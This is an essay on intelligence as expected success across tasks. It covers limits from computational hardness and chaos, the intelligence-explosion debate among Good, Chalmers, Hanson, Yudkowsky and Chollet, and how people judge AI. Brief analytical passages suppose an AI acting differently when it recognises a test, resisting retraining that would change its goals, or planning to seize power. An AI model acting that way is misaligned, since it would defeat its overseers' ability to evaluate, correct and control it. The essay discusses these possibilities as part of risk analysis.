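A system can greatly outperform people only on tasks that leave room for improvement. A perfect score is only about 11% higher than a human score of 0.9 out of 1, but it is a hundred times a human score of 0.01. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two reasons why there might be little room. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly.

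Suppose people score 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.01 on hard but solvable tasks and 0 on impossible ones. The best possible system scores 1 on the first two kinds and 0 on the impossible ones. How far it can surpass people overall depends on the proportion of each kind of task in the distribution.

| Easy | Hard but solvable | Impossible | People's average | Best possible average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
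| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.81 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.46 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

In the last two rows, people fail at about 90% of tasks. The best possible system does ten times as well as people in the first of these rows, but only about twice as well in the second, because most of the hard tasks there are impossible. People who disagree about how powerful a superintelligence could be may therefore disagree more about how many hard tasks are possible than about machines.

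It is hard to know whether a difficult task is solvable until someone solves it. For years, nobody could solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's AI solved it in September 2026 with a 166-page proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians had been getting close and might soon have solved it without AI, but it was still a solvable task on which people had scored zero.

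Easy tasks may also leave more room for improvement than they seem to. A person who gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.003% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. A machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. The machine is only 11% more likely to get a single step right, but it is more than 30,000 times as likely to complete all 100 without an error. The gap is much smaller if people can check and correct their work, so it matters most where mistakes are hard to undo.

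Large groups can do things that individuals can't, such as sending people to the Moon, which is another reason to think that an intelligence could surpass any one person. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that can do whatever ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people could do, each working at 100 times human speed. It would be far more capable than any of us, though it wouldn't know everything. This is a good argument that individuals are nowhere near the limit, but it is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, since some tasks might be impossible for any number of people.

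### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of intelligence. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this, at least for the part of the scale below Einstein. It cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

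Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range in some games. Chess programs took about forty years to go from a rating of 1300, not far above a beginner's, to 2800, a world champion's. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. AI Impacts notes that its best examples are board games, which may not be typical. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from under 1% to human level within months.

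Both views can be right, because the width of the human range depends on the tasks. If we test mice and people on recognising words and following a conversation, a mouse scores 0 and nearly every adult scores above 0.9, so people look almost identical. If we test them on research problems in physics, a mouse and most adults score 0, and the whole range lies between ordinary people and physicists. Yudkowsky's picture holds only if the task distribution includes many tasks of the first kind, or many that no human can do.

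Human brains are also very similar to one another, but AI Impacts warns against inferring from this that a small change in design would take a machine from the village idiot to Einstein. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. People may differ partly because some carry more harmful mutations, and we could learn little from this about how hard it is to build something better than the best of them.

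### Limits from computational hardness

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that we should think less about how clever a machine could be and more about how hard the problems are. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, whoever is solving it. For example, no one knows an efficient method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities. Most experts think no such method exists, and if they are right, a superintelligence won't find one.

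If each city added to a route-planning problem doubles the work, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. This suggests that great intelligence might bring only small gains. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, replies that complexity theory is usually about finding exact answers in the worst case. In practice, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change a problem to make it easier. Warehouses, for example, put barcodes on the floor so that robots can navigate without good vision.

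Chess and Go are also hard in this technical sense, and machines play them much better than people do. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as they had better rules of thumb than ours.

The scoring rule determines how much computational hardness limits a score. If only the shortest possible route counts, very long lists of cities may be impossible for anyone to solve. If any route within 1% of the shortest counts, computers can already do almost as well as a superintelligence could. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* sensibly describes complexity as a soft limit that applies in some circumstances.

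Some limits that experts believed in have also turned out to be wrong. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. The practical effect has been small so far because the new method needs so much computing, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

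AI has proved other limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof that the work needed to multiply two large $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows as about $n^{2.25}$. Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8. The best method known before 2026 was slower, but we now know that no intelligence can improve on this rate with ordinary arithmetic.

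### Limits from chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow so quickly that long predictions become useless. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example with a ball bouncing between three round disks. If the disks have radius $R$ and are a distance $L$ apart, an initial error $d_0$ in the ball's position grows after $N$ bounces to at least

$$d_N=\left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0.$$

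With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, an error in the ball's position grows fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is enough to miss a disk entirely. Quantum mechanics makes a much smaller initial error impossible, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces.

This still leaves some room to do better than people. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces, so predicting eight would be hard but possible. But better measurement soon stops helping much, because making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds only about four bounces.

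A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that this example has no player in it, so it can't show how good a player could become. Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them. Similarly, a couple can put up a tent to stay dry at their wedding, even though nobody can predict the weather a month ahead.

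Chaos therefore limits tasks that require predicting an outcome more than tasks that require producing one. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that control can sometimes replace prediction. A double pendulum, for example, swings chaotically when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Control has limits too, because it usually has to continue for as long as we want the result, and other people may be pushing the system in a different direction.

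*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also points out that people still manage to plan in the same chaotic world. Chaos would keep a superintelligence close to our level only if we had already found most of the patterns that make planning possible. The recent proofs show that in mathematics we had not found most of them. They are much weaker evidence about politics or the economy, where nobody knows how many useful patterns are left to find.

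## What task success implies about an intelligence explosion and about power

An AI that was good at finding new patterns might find better ways to build AI. The statistician I. J. Good developed this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

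### Good's argument in terms of tasks

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supposes that people build a machine more intelligent than they are, and therefore better at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, and so more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. Chalmers applies the same reasoning to the second machine and its successors, until there is AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

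Chalmers acknowledges that this assumes we can compare intelligence between systems. If intelligence is expected success, a task distribution lets us compare them, but then the argument fails. A machine can have a higher average than people without being better at designing AI, which is only one kind of task. Even if the first machine is better than people at designing AI, the second might have a higher average than the first because it is better at medicine and law, while being slightly worse at designing AI, and the sequence could end there.

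Good's definition rules this out because his machine surpasses people at everything. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, and designing AI could be one of them. But Good's definition is much stronger than the argument needs. A machine that failed at every task except designing AI could start the sequence, as long as its successors were better at designing AI too. Chollet rejects the argument, but he describes it in similar terms in an interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, saying that building a problem-solving AI is itself a problem, so the AI might be able to solve it.

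In terms of tasks, then, the argument has three premises:

1. Some AI will be better than people at designing AI.
2. Each generation will design a successor that is better still at designing AI, and the gains won't shrink too quickly.
3. AI that is extremely good at designing AI will become, or will build, AI that is extremely good at most other tasks.

None of these premises requires a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. A partial ordering is enough for the first two premises, which compare systems at only one kind of work.

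The condition about shrinking gains is easy to overlook. Prinz (2012) paraphrases Chalmers's reasoning as an induction in which intelligence of degree $n$ leads to intelligence of degree $n+1$, which makes all the steps the same size. If the gains instead shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, every generation improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches 2.

### How fast AI could improve

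Expected success can't explode, because it can't exceed 1. Chalmers imagines that each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last and twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years to design its successor, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. But a system with an expected success of 0.5 can improve by 10% only seven times, because an eighth improvement would take it above 1.

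Other scales have no maximum, but the choice of scale determines whether growth looks explosive. If a system's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. We can avoid this problem by asking when AI will first be able to do a particular task, since the date is the same on both scales.

For designing AI, a useful scale is the speed of research compared with today, which we can call $s$. Better AI raises $s$, but further improvements may become harder to find. A simple model combines the two effects in one number, $p$:

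$$\frac{ds}{dt}=0.1\,s^{p},$$

where $t$ is in months. Research speed starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a month, whatever $p$ is.

| $p$ | Growth of research speed | Time until research is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | becomes infinite after 10 months | 10 months |
| 1 | exponential | 6 years |
| 0.5 | slower than exponential | 51 years |
| 0 | in a straight line | 830 years |

All four cases begin the same way, so a few months of rapid progress would be little evidence of which one we were in. The 2013 report that Yudkowsky announced in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* centres on a similar question. He asks how much more thinking we get by investing the products of thinking in larger, faster or better-designed minds.

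In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the returns will probably be too low for an intelligence explosion. He points out that growth which looks explosive often levels off. Under a 1960 model, world population would become infinite by 2026. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold.

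Over those 43 years, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years because companies kept spending more on research. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings means each doubling needed roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If AI followed the same pattern, progress would speed up whenever a doubling of AI's abilities added more than 14% to the effective research effort, and slow down if it added less and nobody made up the difference. Nobody knows either figure for AI. Thorstad is right that an explosion doesn't follow just from AI improving AI, but falling research productivity doesn't rule one out.

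### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson doubts that one discovery could make a machine better at everything. In a 2011 parody called "The Betterness Explosion", he imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to improve himself, including his ability to improve the theory. Soon this person can make better jokes, businesses and armies. The story is absurd because these things have too little in common for a single theory to improve them all. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, since it covers "basically all mental tasks".

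The parody is a good reply to anyone who expects a single insight to improve everything. But mental tasks have more in common with each other than all the things we might want to improve do. For example, a faster computer with more memory can help with both chess and translation, but it doesn't make a sofa more comfortable. The parody mainly challenges the third premise. It has less force against the first two, because AI research is a much narrower set of tasks than everything the mind does.

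Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated the subject in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts along with later material. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. The closest real case he knows of is that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. Engelbart wanted computers to help his team build better tools for building tools. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Hanson concludes that good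 tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool improves one part of a job by 50%, and that part makes up 5% of performance, the whole job improves by 2.5%. If the part makes up half of performance, the gain is 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. Engelbart made it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he couldn't improve the parts of the brain that think of one. If an AI did most of the thinking itself, improving the AI would improve a much larger part of the work.

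Hanson prefers to rely on the history of economic growth. The economy has always had loops in which one improvement helps produce another, but he counts only three times in the last few million years when growth suddenly and permanently became much faster: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other new factors had no such effect, so he sees no special reason to expect it from AI that can redesign itself. Yudkowsky objects that economists developed their models for a world where human brains do all the research and never get larger or faster.

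Hanson's history is a good reason to doubt that an obscure AI could take over the world in a weekend, which is how he describes Yudkowsky's position. That history is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, because none of the earlier factors replaced the researchers. Yudkowsky's reply also gives us a quantity to measure, the share of AI research that AI can do.

### AI research as many tasks

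Designing AI involves choosing a problem, thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. If AI does a share $f$ of this work $k$ times faster than people, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

If AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes about nine times faster. Even infinite speed on that 90% would make research only ten times faster. The tasks that AI speeds up least can therefore affect the pace of research much more than the average speedup does.

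In 2026, AI was very uneven at these tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Judging research was harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and found that two scored near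 chance and one scored below it.

Poor judgement matters little when experiments are cheap, because an AI can try each proposal and keep the one that works. When experiments are expensive, small differences in judgement can add up. Suppose a laboratory picks one of 1,024 proposals by comparing them in pairs over ten rounds. The best proposal has about a 7% chance of winning if each choice is right 77% of the time, but only about a 0.6% chance if each choice is right 60% of the time. The agents that beat the experienced researchers could measure whether their ideas worked, but a developer planning a very large training run may be able to afford only one attempt.

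These results support the first premise for the parts of AI research that have clear scores, but not yet for all of it. Computing power could be another bottleneck. Ngo points out that an AI is more likely to improve by designing a better training process than by editing itself directly, and retraining may take a lot of computing power no matter how quickly the AI comes up with the design.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

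Chollet argued in his 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on its surroundings. He wrote that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would be little more than a hairless ape, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power or solve the hardest problems on their own. Because building AI takes a whole civilisation, he didn't expect any single AI to design a better one.

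Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks we can't infer the limits of intelligence from differences between people, because human brains are all very similar. Someone who inferred those limits from the cleverest chimpanzees alone could have concluded that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

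Chollet had also used the no free lunch theorem to deny that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky replies with three ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, so after four heads and no tails, it predicts another head with a probability of 5/6. This rule gradually learns the bias of any coin, but it never notices a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. A person does. The fixed rule still does slightly better on its own coin, so neither of the others dominates it, but each of them copes with more of the situations we actually meet.

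His best counterexample to the claim about civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days without studying any human games and surpassed what people had learned about it over centuries. This shows that a machine doesn't always need the knowledge a civilisation has accumulated. But Go has an exact scoring rule and a computer can play millions of games quickly, while most ideas in AI research are harder to score and slower to test.

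Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He takes this as evidence that human groups use their combined brainpower inefficiently. Ngo expects superintelligence to consist of many copies of an AI working together. This would provide an enormous amount of labour, but the copies could be inefficient too, so a thousand of them might not achieve a thousand times as much as one. To do that, they would need to share what they learned much better than people do.

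Chollet's other evidence was that science had progressed at a steady pace for decades despite having more people and better tools. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky largely accepts this for recent science but blames bureaucracy. AI proofs, such as the one for the Navier-Stokes problem, show that mathematics no longer progresses at a steady pace. They suggest that human thinking was a bottleneck in mathematics, which needs no laboratories, but they are weaker evidence about fields that have to wait for experiments.

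### Whether AI can check its successors

Even if an AI can design a better successor, it still has to recognise that the successor is better. Majumdar argues that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an AI certifying that it, or its successor, is an AGI. His proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

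Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that works for every program, whereas an AI has to judge only the successors it designs, and it can choose designs that are easy to check. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies here, because it depends on programs that may run forever. Majumdar's definition limits each agent's computation, so every test eventually ends.

An AI can also improve its successors without certifying anything, by testing them on a sample of tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and we draw $n$ tasks at random, then at least 95% of the time the average on the sample will differ from the true expected success by no more than

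$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 tasks this is about 0.04, even if the distribution contains infinitely many tasks. An AI could easily tell whether its successor had improved from 0.6 to 0.8. Smaller gains take many more tasks to confirm, and a similar formula gives about 74,000 tasks for measuring the difference between two systems to within 0.01. But the process doesn't have to get every decision right. Evolution produced the human brain despite many mistakes, without any check that each change was an improvement.

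Majumdar accepts that an AI may measurably improve on the tasks it observes, so his result doesn't rule out self-improvement. But it does point to a difficulty with safety. If a successor passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. That may be acceptable for a translator, but not if one failure could be catastrophic. A successor might also behave differently when it recognises a test.

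Ngo suggests that this could slow an AI down, because it would want to be sure that retraining wouldn't change its goals. That is possible, but an AI might not care whether its goals changed, or might retrain without being sure, as human developers do now.

### From success to power

Success at most tasks doesn't depend on who else is attempting them. A proof is correct even if someone else finds it first. But power often depends on contested tasks, such as winning an election, a market or a war, where other people are trying to make the system fail. The usual rating system in chess predicts that a player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent will score, on average,

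$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game. A system that is 400 points ahead of everyone else scores 91%. If its rivals acquire a system only 50 points behind, it scores 57%, although it plays as well as before. If everyone has the same system, each copy scores 50% however good it is.

We therefore can't predict how much power any one system will have just from how well AI does uncontested tasks. We also need to know how far that system is ahead of its rivals. Hanson thinks that ideas leak, competitors copy one another and companies depend on suppliers, so gains usually spread. When he considered a race to copy human brains onto computers, he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. But a year matters more when progress is faster, so a fast intelligence explosion could turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one. A one-year lead puts the leader ahead by a factor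 of two if AI's abilities double every year, and by a factor of about 4,000 if they double every month.

Contested tasks often involve long plans, in which small errors compound. A plan with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time works 37% of the time. If failure has no consequences, an AI that makes ten independent attempts at such a plan has a 99% chance that at least one works. But a failed attempt to seize power might warn everyone else, so the AI might not get ten attempts. It also faces opponents who look for the weakest step in its plan.

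Stuart Armstrong argues in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that a system doesn't need a high average ability to be powerful. In his example, he scores social, spatial and scientific ability from 0 to 100 and measures a system's power by multiplying the three scores. He considers three systems that are equally hard to build.

| Abilities | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
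| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, even though power is the product of the abilities and each weak ability reduces it. Whether this holds in practice depends on how well specialists can work together. Armstrong supposes that a system with abilities 100, 5 and 5 and another with 5, 100 and 5 might combine to give only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205. Combining perfectly would give 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000.

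Armstrong doubted general intelligence partly because AI had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general ones. That was a fair summary in 2014, but today's best models do well at coding, mathematics and unfamiliar games. His point about specialists still matters, because a person can supply what a narrow system lacks. For example, someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need an AI's help only with the biology.

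### Many services or one general agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future in which AI is many services, each built for particular tasks. Together they could do more than any person, including most of the work of improving AI, though none of them would be a general agent. Ngo doubts that this approach will be enough. He accepts that it will achieve a lot where data is plentiful, and thinks it might even automate most of medicine, law and mathematics. But a chief executive has to choose a strategy, hire people and write speeches, and each decision depends on the company and the world around it. There are too few chief executives to provide enough training data, and their work would be very hard to simulate. Ngo therefore expects developers to train AI on other tasks until it can generalise to a chief executive's work.

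So far, progress has looked more like Ngo's picture, since the same language model can write code, answer medical questions and work out an unfamiliar game. But companies also build products by giving a general model instructions and tools for a particular job, so the two approaches can be combined. The difference between a collection of services and a single agent matters for safety, even though it doesn't affect expected success. A single agent that can do everything could itself form a plan to seize power. If no service pursues a goal beyond its own job, such a plan would have to come from the services' users or from how the services interact.

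Ngo also separates the ability to do a task from the motivation to use that ability. Expected success combines the two, so a system that could pass 90% of tasks but tries on only half of them scores 45%. A high score is good evidence of ability, but a low score may come from a lack of ability or effort. This is especially important for dangerous tasks, which developers train models to refuse. A model might score close to zero at designing weapons and still know how to do it, and anyone who got around the refusals could use that knowledge.

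Some arguments that AI is dangerous are just as strong when intelligence is defined as success across tasks. The case for worrying about misuse requires only one dangerous skill and a person who wants to do harm. The case for preparing for very rapid progress depends on AI being good at AI research and the returns to that research staying high, but not on AI wanting anything. Neither argument depends on whether intelligence is a single quantity.

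The argument that AI will take control from people needs further premises. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees makes it plausible that a large enough advantage at the right tasks brings power. But Hanson thinks humans got ahead of chimpanzees mainly by accumulating knowledge through culture, and AI systems will start out in a world where people already do that. An AI would have to be much better than people, and the AI systems working with them, at the contested tasks that decide who has control. It would also have to seek control, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Ngo's distinction means we can't infer from an AI's abilities that it would do so.

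Good recognised a version of this problem in his passage on the intelligence explosion, where he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the passage. Chalmers also quotes it but leaves out this condition, which affects whether people would still be in charge of the machines, though not whether machines can design better ones.

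## Whether people's judgements of intelligence follow task success

Arguments about an intelligence explosion make sense if "more intelligent" means better at certain tasks, such as designing AI. But people interpret these arguments using their own ideas of intelligence. Someone who pictures a machine with a huge vocabulary and a perfect memory for facts may reasonably wonder why it would be dangerous.

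### What we should see

If people judged intelligence by expected success, a failure would lower their opinion of a system by no more than the weight of the task. Suppose one in a thousand requests to a chatbot asks it to count the letters in a word. Getting all of these wrong would lower its score by 0.001. If a fifth of requests were for emails, getting half of those wrong would lower its score by 0.1. Fluency would count only on tasks that need it, so a well-written but wrong answer about tax would score zero. People would judge a system the same way whether it reasoned its way to an answer or looked it up.

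These predictions are hard to test because people can't see expected success and have to guess it from a few results. An employer who prefers articulate candidates may care only about how well they will do the job, and treat being articulate as a clue. To find out whether being articulate matters to the employer in itself, we would have to tell the employer how well each candidate does the job and see whether the employer still prefers the articulate ones. Most studies of how people think about intelligence don't do this.

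### What the public and psychologists mean

The best-known study is by Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein (1981). Sternberg's *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), an earlier report of the study, describes three experiments. In the first, people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station listed behaviours typical of intelligence or of a lack of it. Experts and other adults then rated these behaviours. In the last experiment, non-experts read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was.

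The ratings fell into three groups, as Sternberg (1985) recounts in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*. These were practical problem-solving (such as reasoning well and seeing all aspects of a problem), verbal ability (such as being fluent and conversing well), and social competence (such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are). The experts' ratings produced similar groups.

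Problem-solving fits a success-based definition easily, and verbal ability fits if conversation is one of the tasks. Admitting mistakes fits less easily. It may help people learn, but it seems more a matter of good character than of success, and many people succeed without it.

Sternberg thinks these results support Neisser's 1979 proposal that we call people intelligent to the extent that they resemble an imagined ideal. Ranking humans by this resemblance may give much the same order as ranking them by expected success. In the 1981 study, people who described themselves as closer to the ideal tended to do better on an IQ test. But a machine could resemble the ideal in conversation and still fail at most of what an intelligent person can do.

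People also seem to leave some kinds of success out of their judgements of intelligence. In 1985, Sternberg asked 285 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and 30 other adults, to rate how typical various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Every group except the philosophers saw intelligence as closer to wisdom than to creativity. Yet people can do well or badly at producing original work, so a broad task distribution would include it.

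More recently, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, asked 402 young American adults what "being intelligent" meant. Almost half mentioned knowledge, 30% mentioned several kinds or components of intelligence, 29% mentioned mastery, and only 6% mentioned creativity. Many answers were about applying knowledge, not just having a good memory. Still, these people might consider M, the system that memorised 90 answers and couldn't learn anything, more intelligent than Chollet does.

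Some evidence supports the prediction that common tasks count most. Coane and colleagues cite research in which rural African communities emphasised the practical and social abilities that people need for routine tasks. If each community gives more weight to the tasks its members often face, people in different places could disagree about who is intelligent even if they all judge by success.

### How people judge AI

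Fluency can make a system seem much more capable than it is. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with knowledge and reasoning it didn't have. Similarly, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* argues that people attribute consciousness to language models largely because of their fluency, while attributing little to many animals. However, someone could think a chatbot is intelligent without thinking it is conscious.

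The way a system is described also affects how people judge it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, then rated the models on 40 mental capacities, which covered much more than intelligence. Presenting the models as companions changed the ratings, although it made the models no better at any task.

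Whether people care about a system's method may depend on which kind of intelligence they are judging. *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* sorted people's ratings of artificial agents into groups. One group, "personal intelligence", consisted of logical thought, decision-making and knowledge. Not being mechanical and not following predefined rules belonged to a separate group, "social intelligence". So people may accept that a rule-following machine is good at logic but still find it lacking in social intelligence.

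The most direct test of how people react to failures is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026). They showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would break even, on average, by paying 50 cents times that rate.

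| Errors seen | Break-even price | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than task success did. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. But if those doubts had lowered every estimate by the same proportion, the bids after five errors would still have been 56% of the bids after one, rather than the 78% observed.

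Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. We would expect this if people judged by success, since the system made three errors in ten either way. However, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate if its errors were on easy tasks. People may therefore be better at ignoring how odd a failure is when they have money at stake, or when they have just seen a summary of the results, as these participants had.

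*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. That expectation is reasonable at first, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But people who hold on to it will trust a system too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong.

### AI researchers

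AI researchers spend much of their time measuring task success, so we might expect them to judge intelligence by it. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from AI, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked which criteria were relevant to intelligence and which ones current language models did not meet.

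| Criterion | Relevant | Lacking in models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adapting to new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Achieving defined goals | 55% | 32% |

More researchers chose success in new situations than success in familiar ones. This result fits a success-based definition if most of the tasks in the distribution are new. The figure for reasoning is harder to interpret, because it could mean that researchers care about how a system reaches its answers, or only that they care about success at problems that require reasoning.

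Only about 29% of the researchers agreed that current language models were intelligent. More of them called ants intelligent, and amoebas were the only living things on the list that got less agreement than language models. The question was yes-or-no, so the answers don't show that researchers thought ants were more intelligent than language models. Someone could believe that ants have a little intelligence and that language models have none because they lack some essential ingredient. But that person isn't judging by expected success, at least not on tasks that people care about, since an ant can't do any of them.

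The answers also depended on who was judging. About 56% of students called the models intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. The two groups chose mostly the same criteria, but they may have known different things about the models or set different thresholds. Expected success is a matter of degree, so people who agree on every score can still disagree about whether a system is "intelligent".

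These opinions are now old, and the best models now match people on ARC-AGI, a generalisation test. Such tests were the most widely accepted measure of intelligence, though only 37% of the researchers accepted them. If the researchers do judge intelligence by generalisation, a new survey should find many more than 29% calling the models intelligent. Otherwise, the criteria they gave were probably not their real reasons, or they have since adopted new ones.

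### Tasks that stop counting

Some people define intelligence as whatever AI can't yet do. The researcher John Vastola objects to this in *What is intelligence?* (2025) because what AI can't do keeps changing, sometimes faster than we expect. The definition also makes progress impossible to measure. If a machine can do 90 out of 100 tasks and we remove those 90, it scores zero on the remaining ten. If we keep removing tasks as it learns them, it will score zero until none are left. The argument that Magnus Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess treats people in a similar way.

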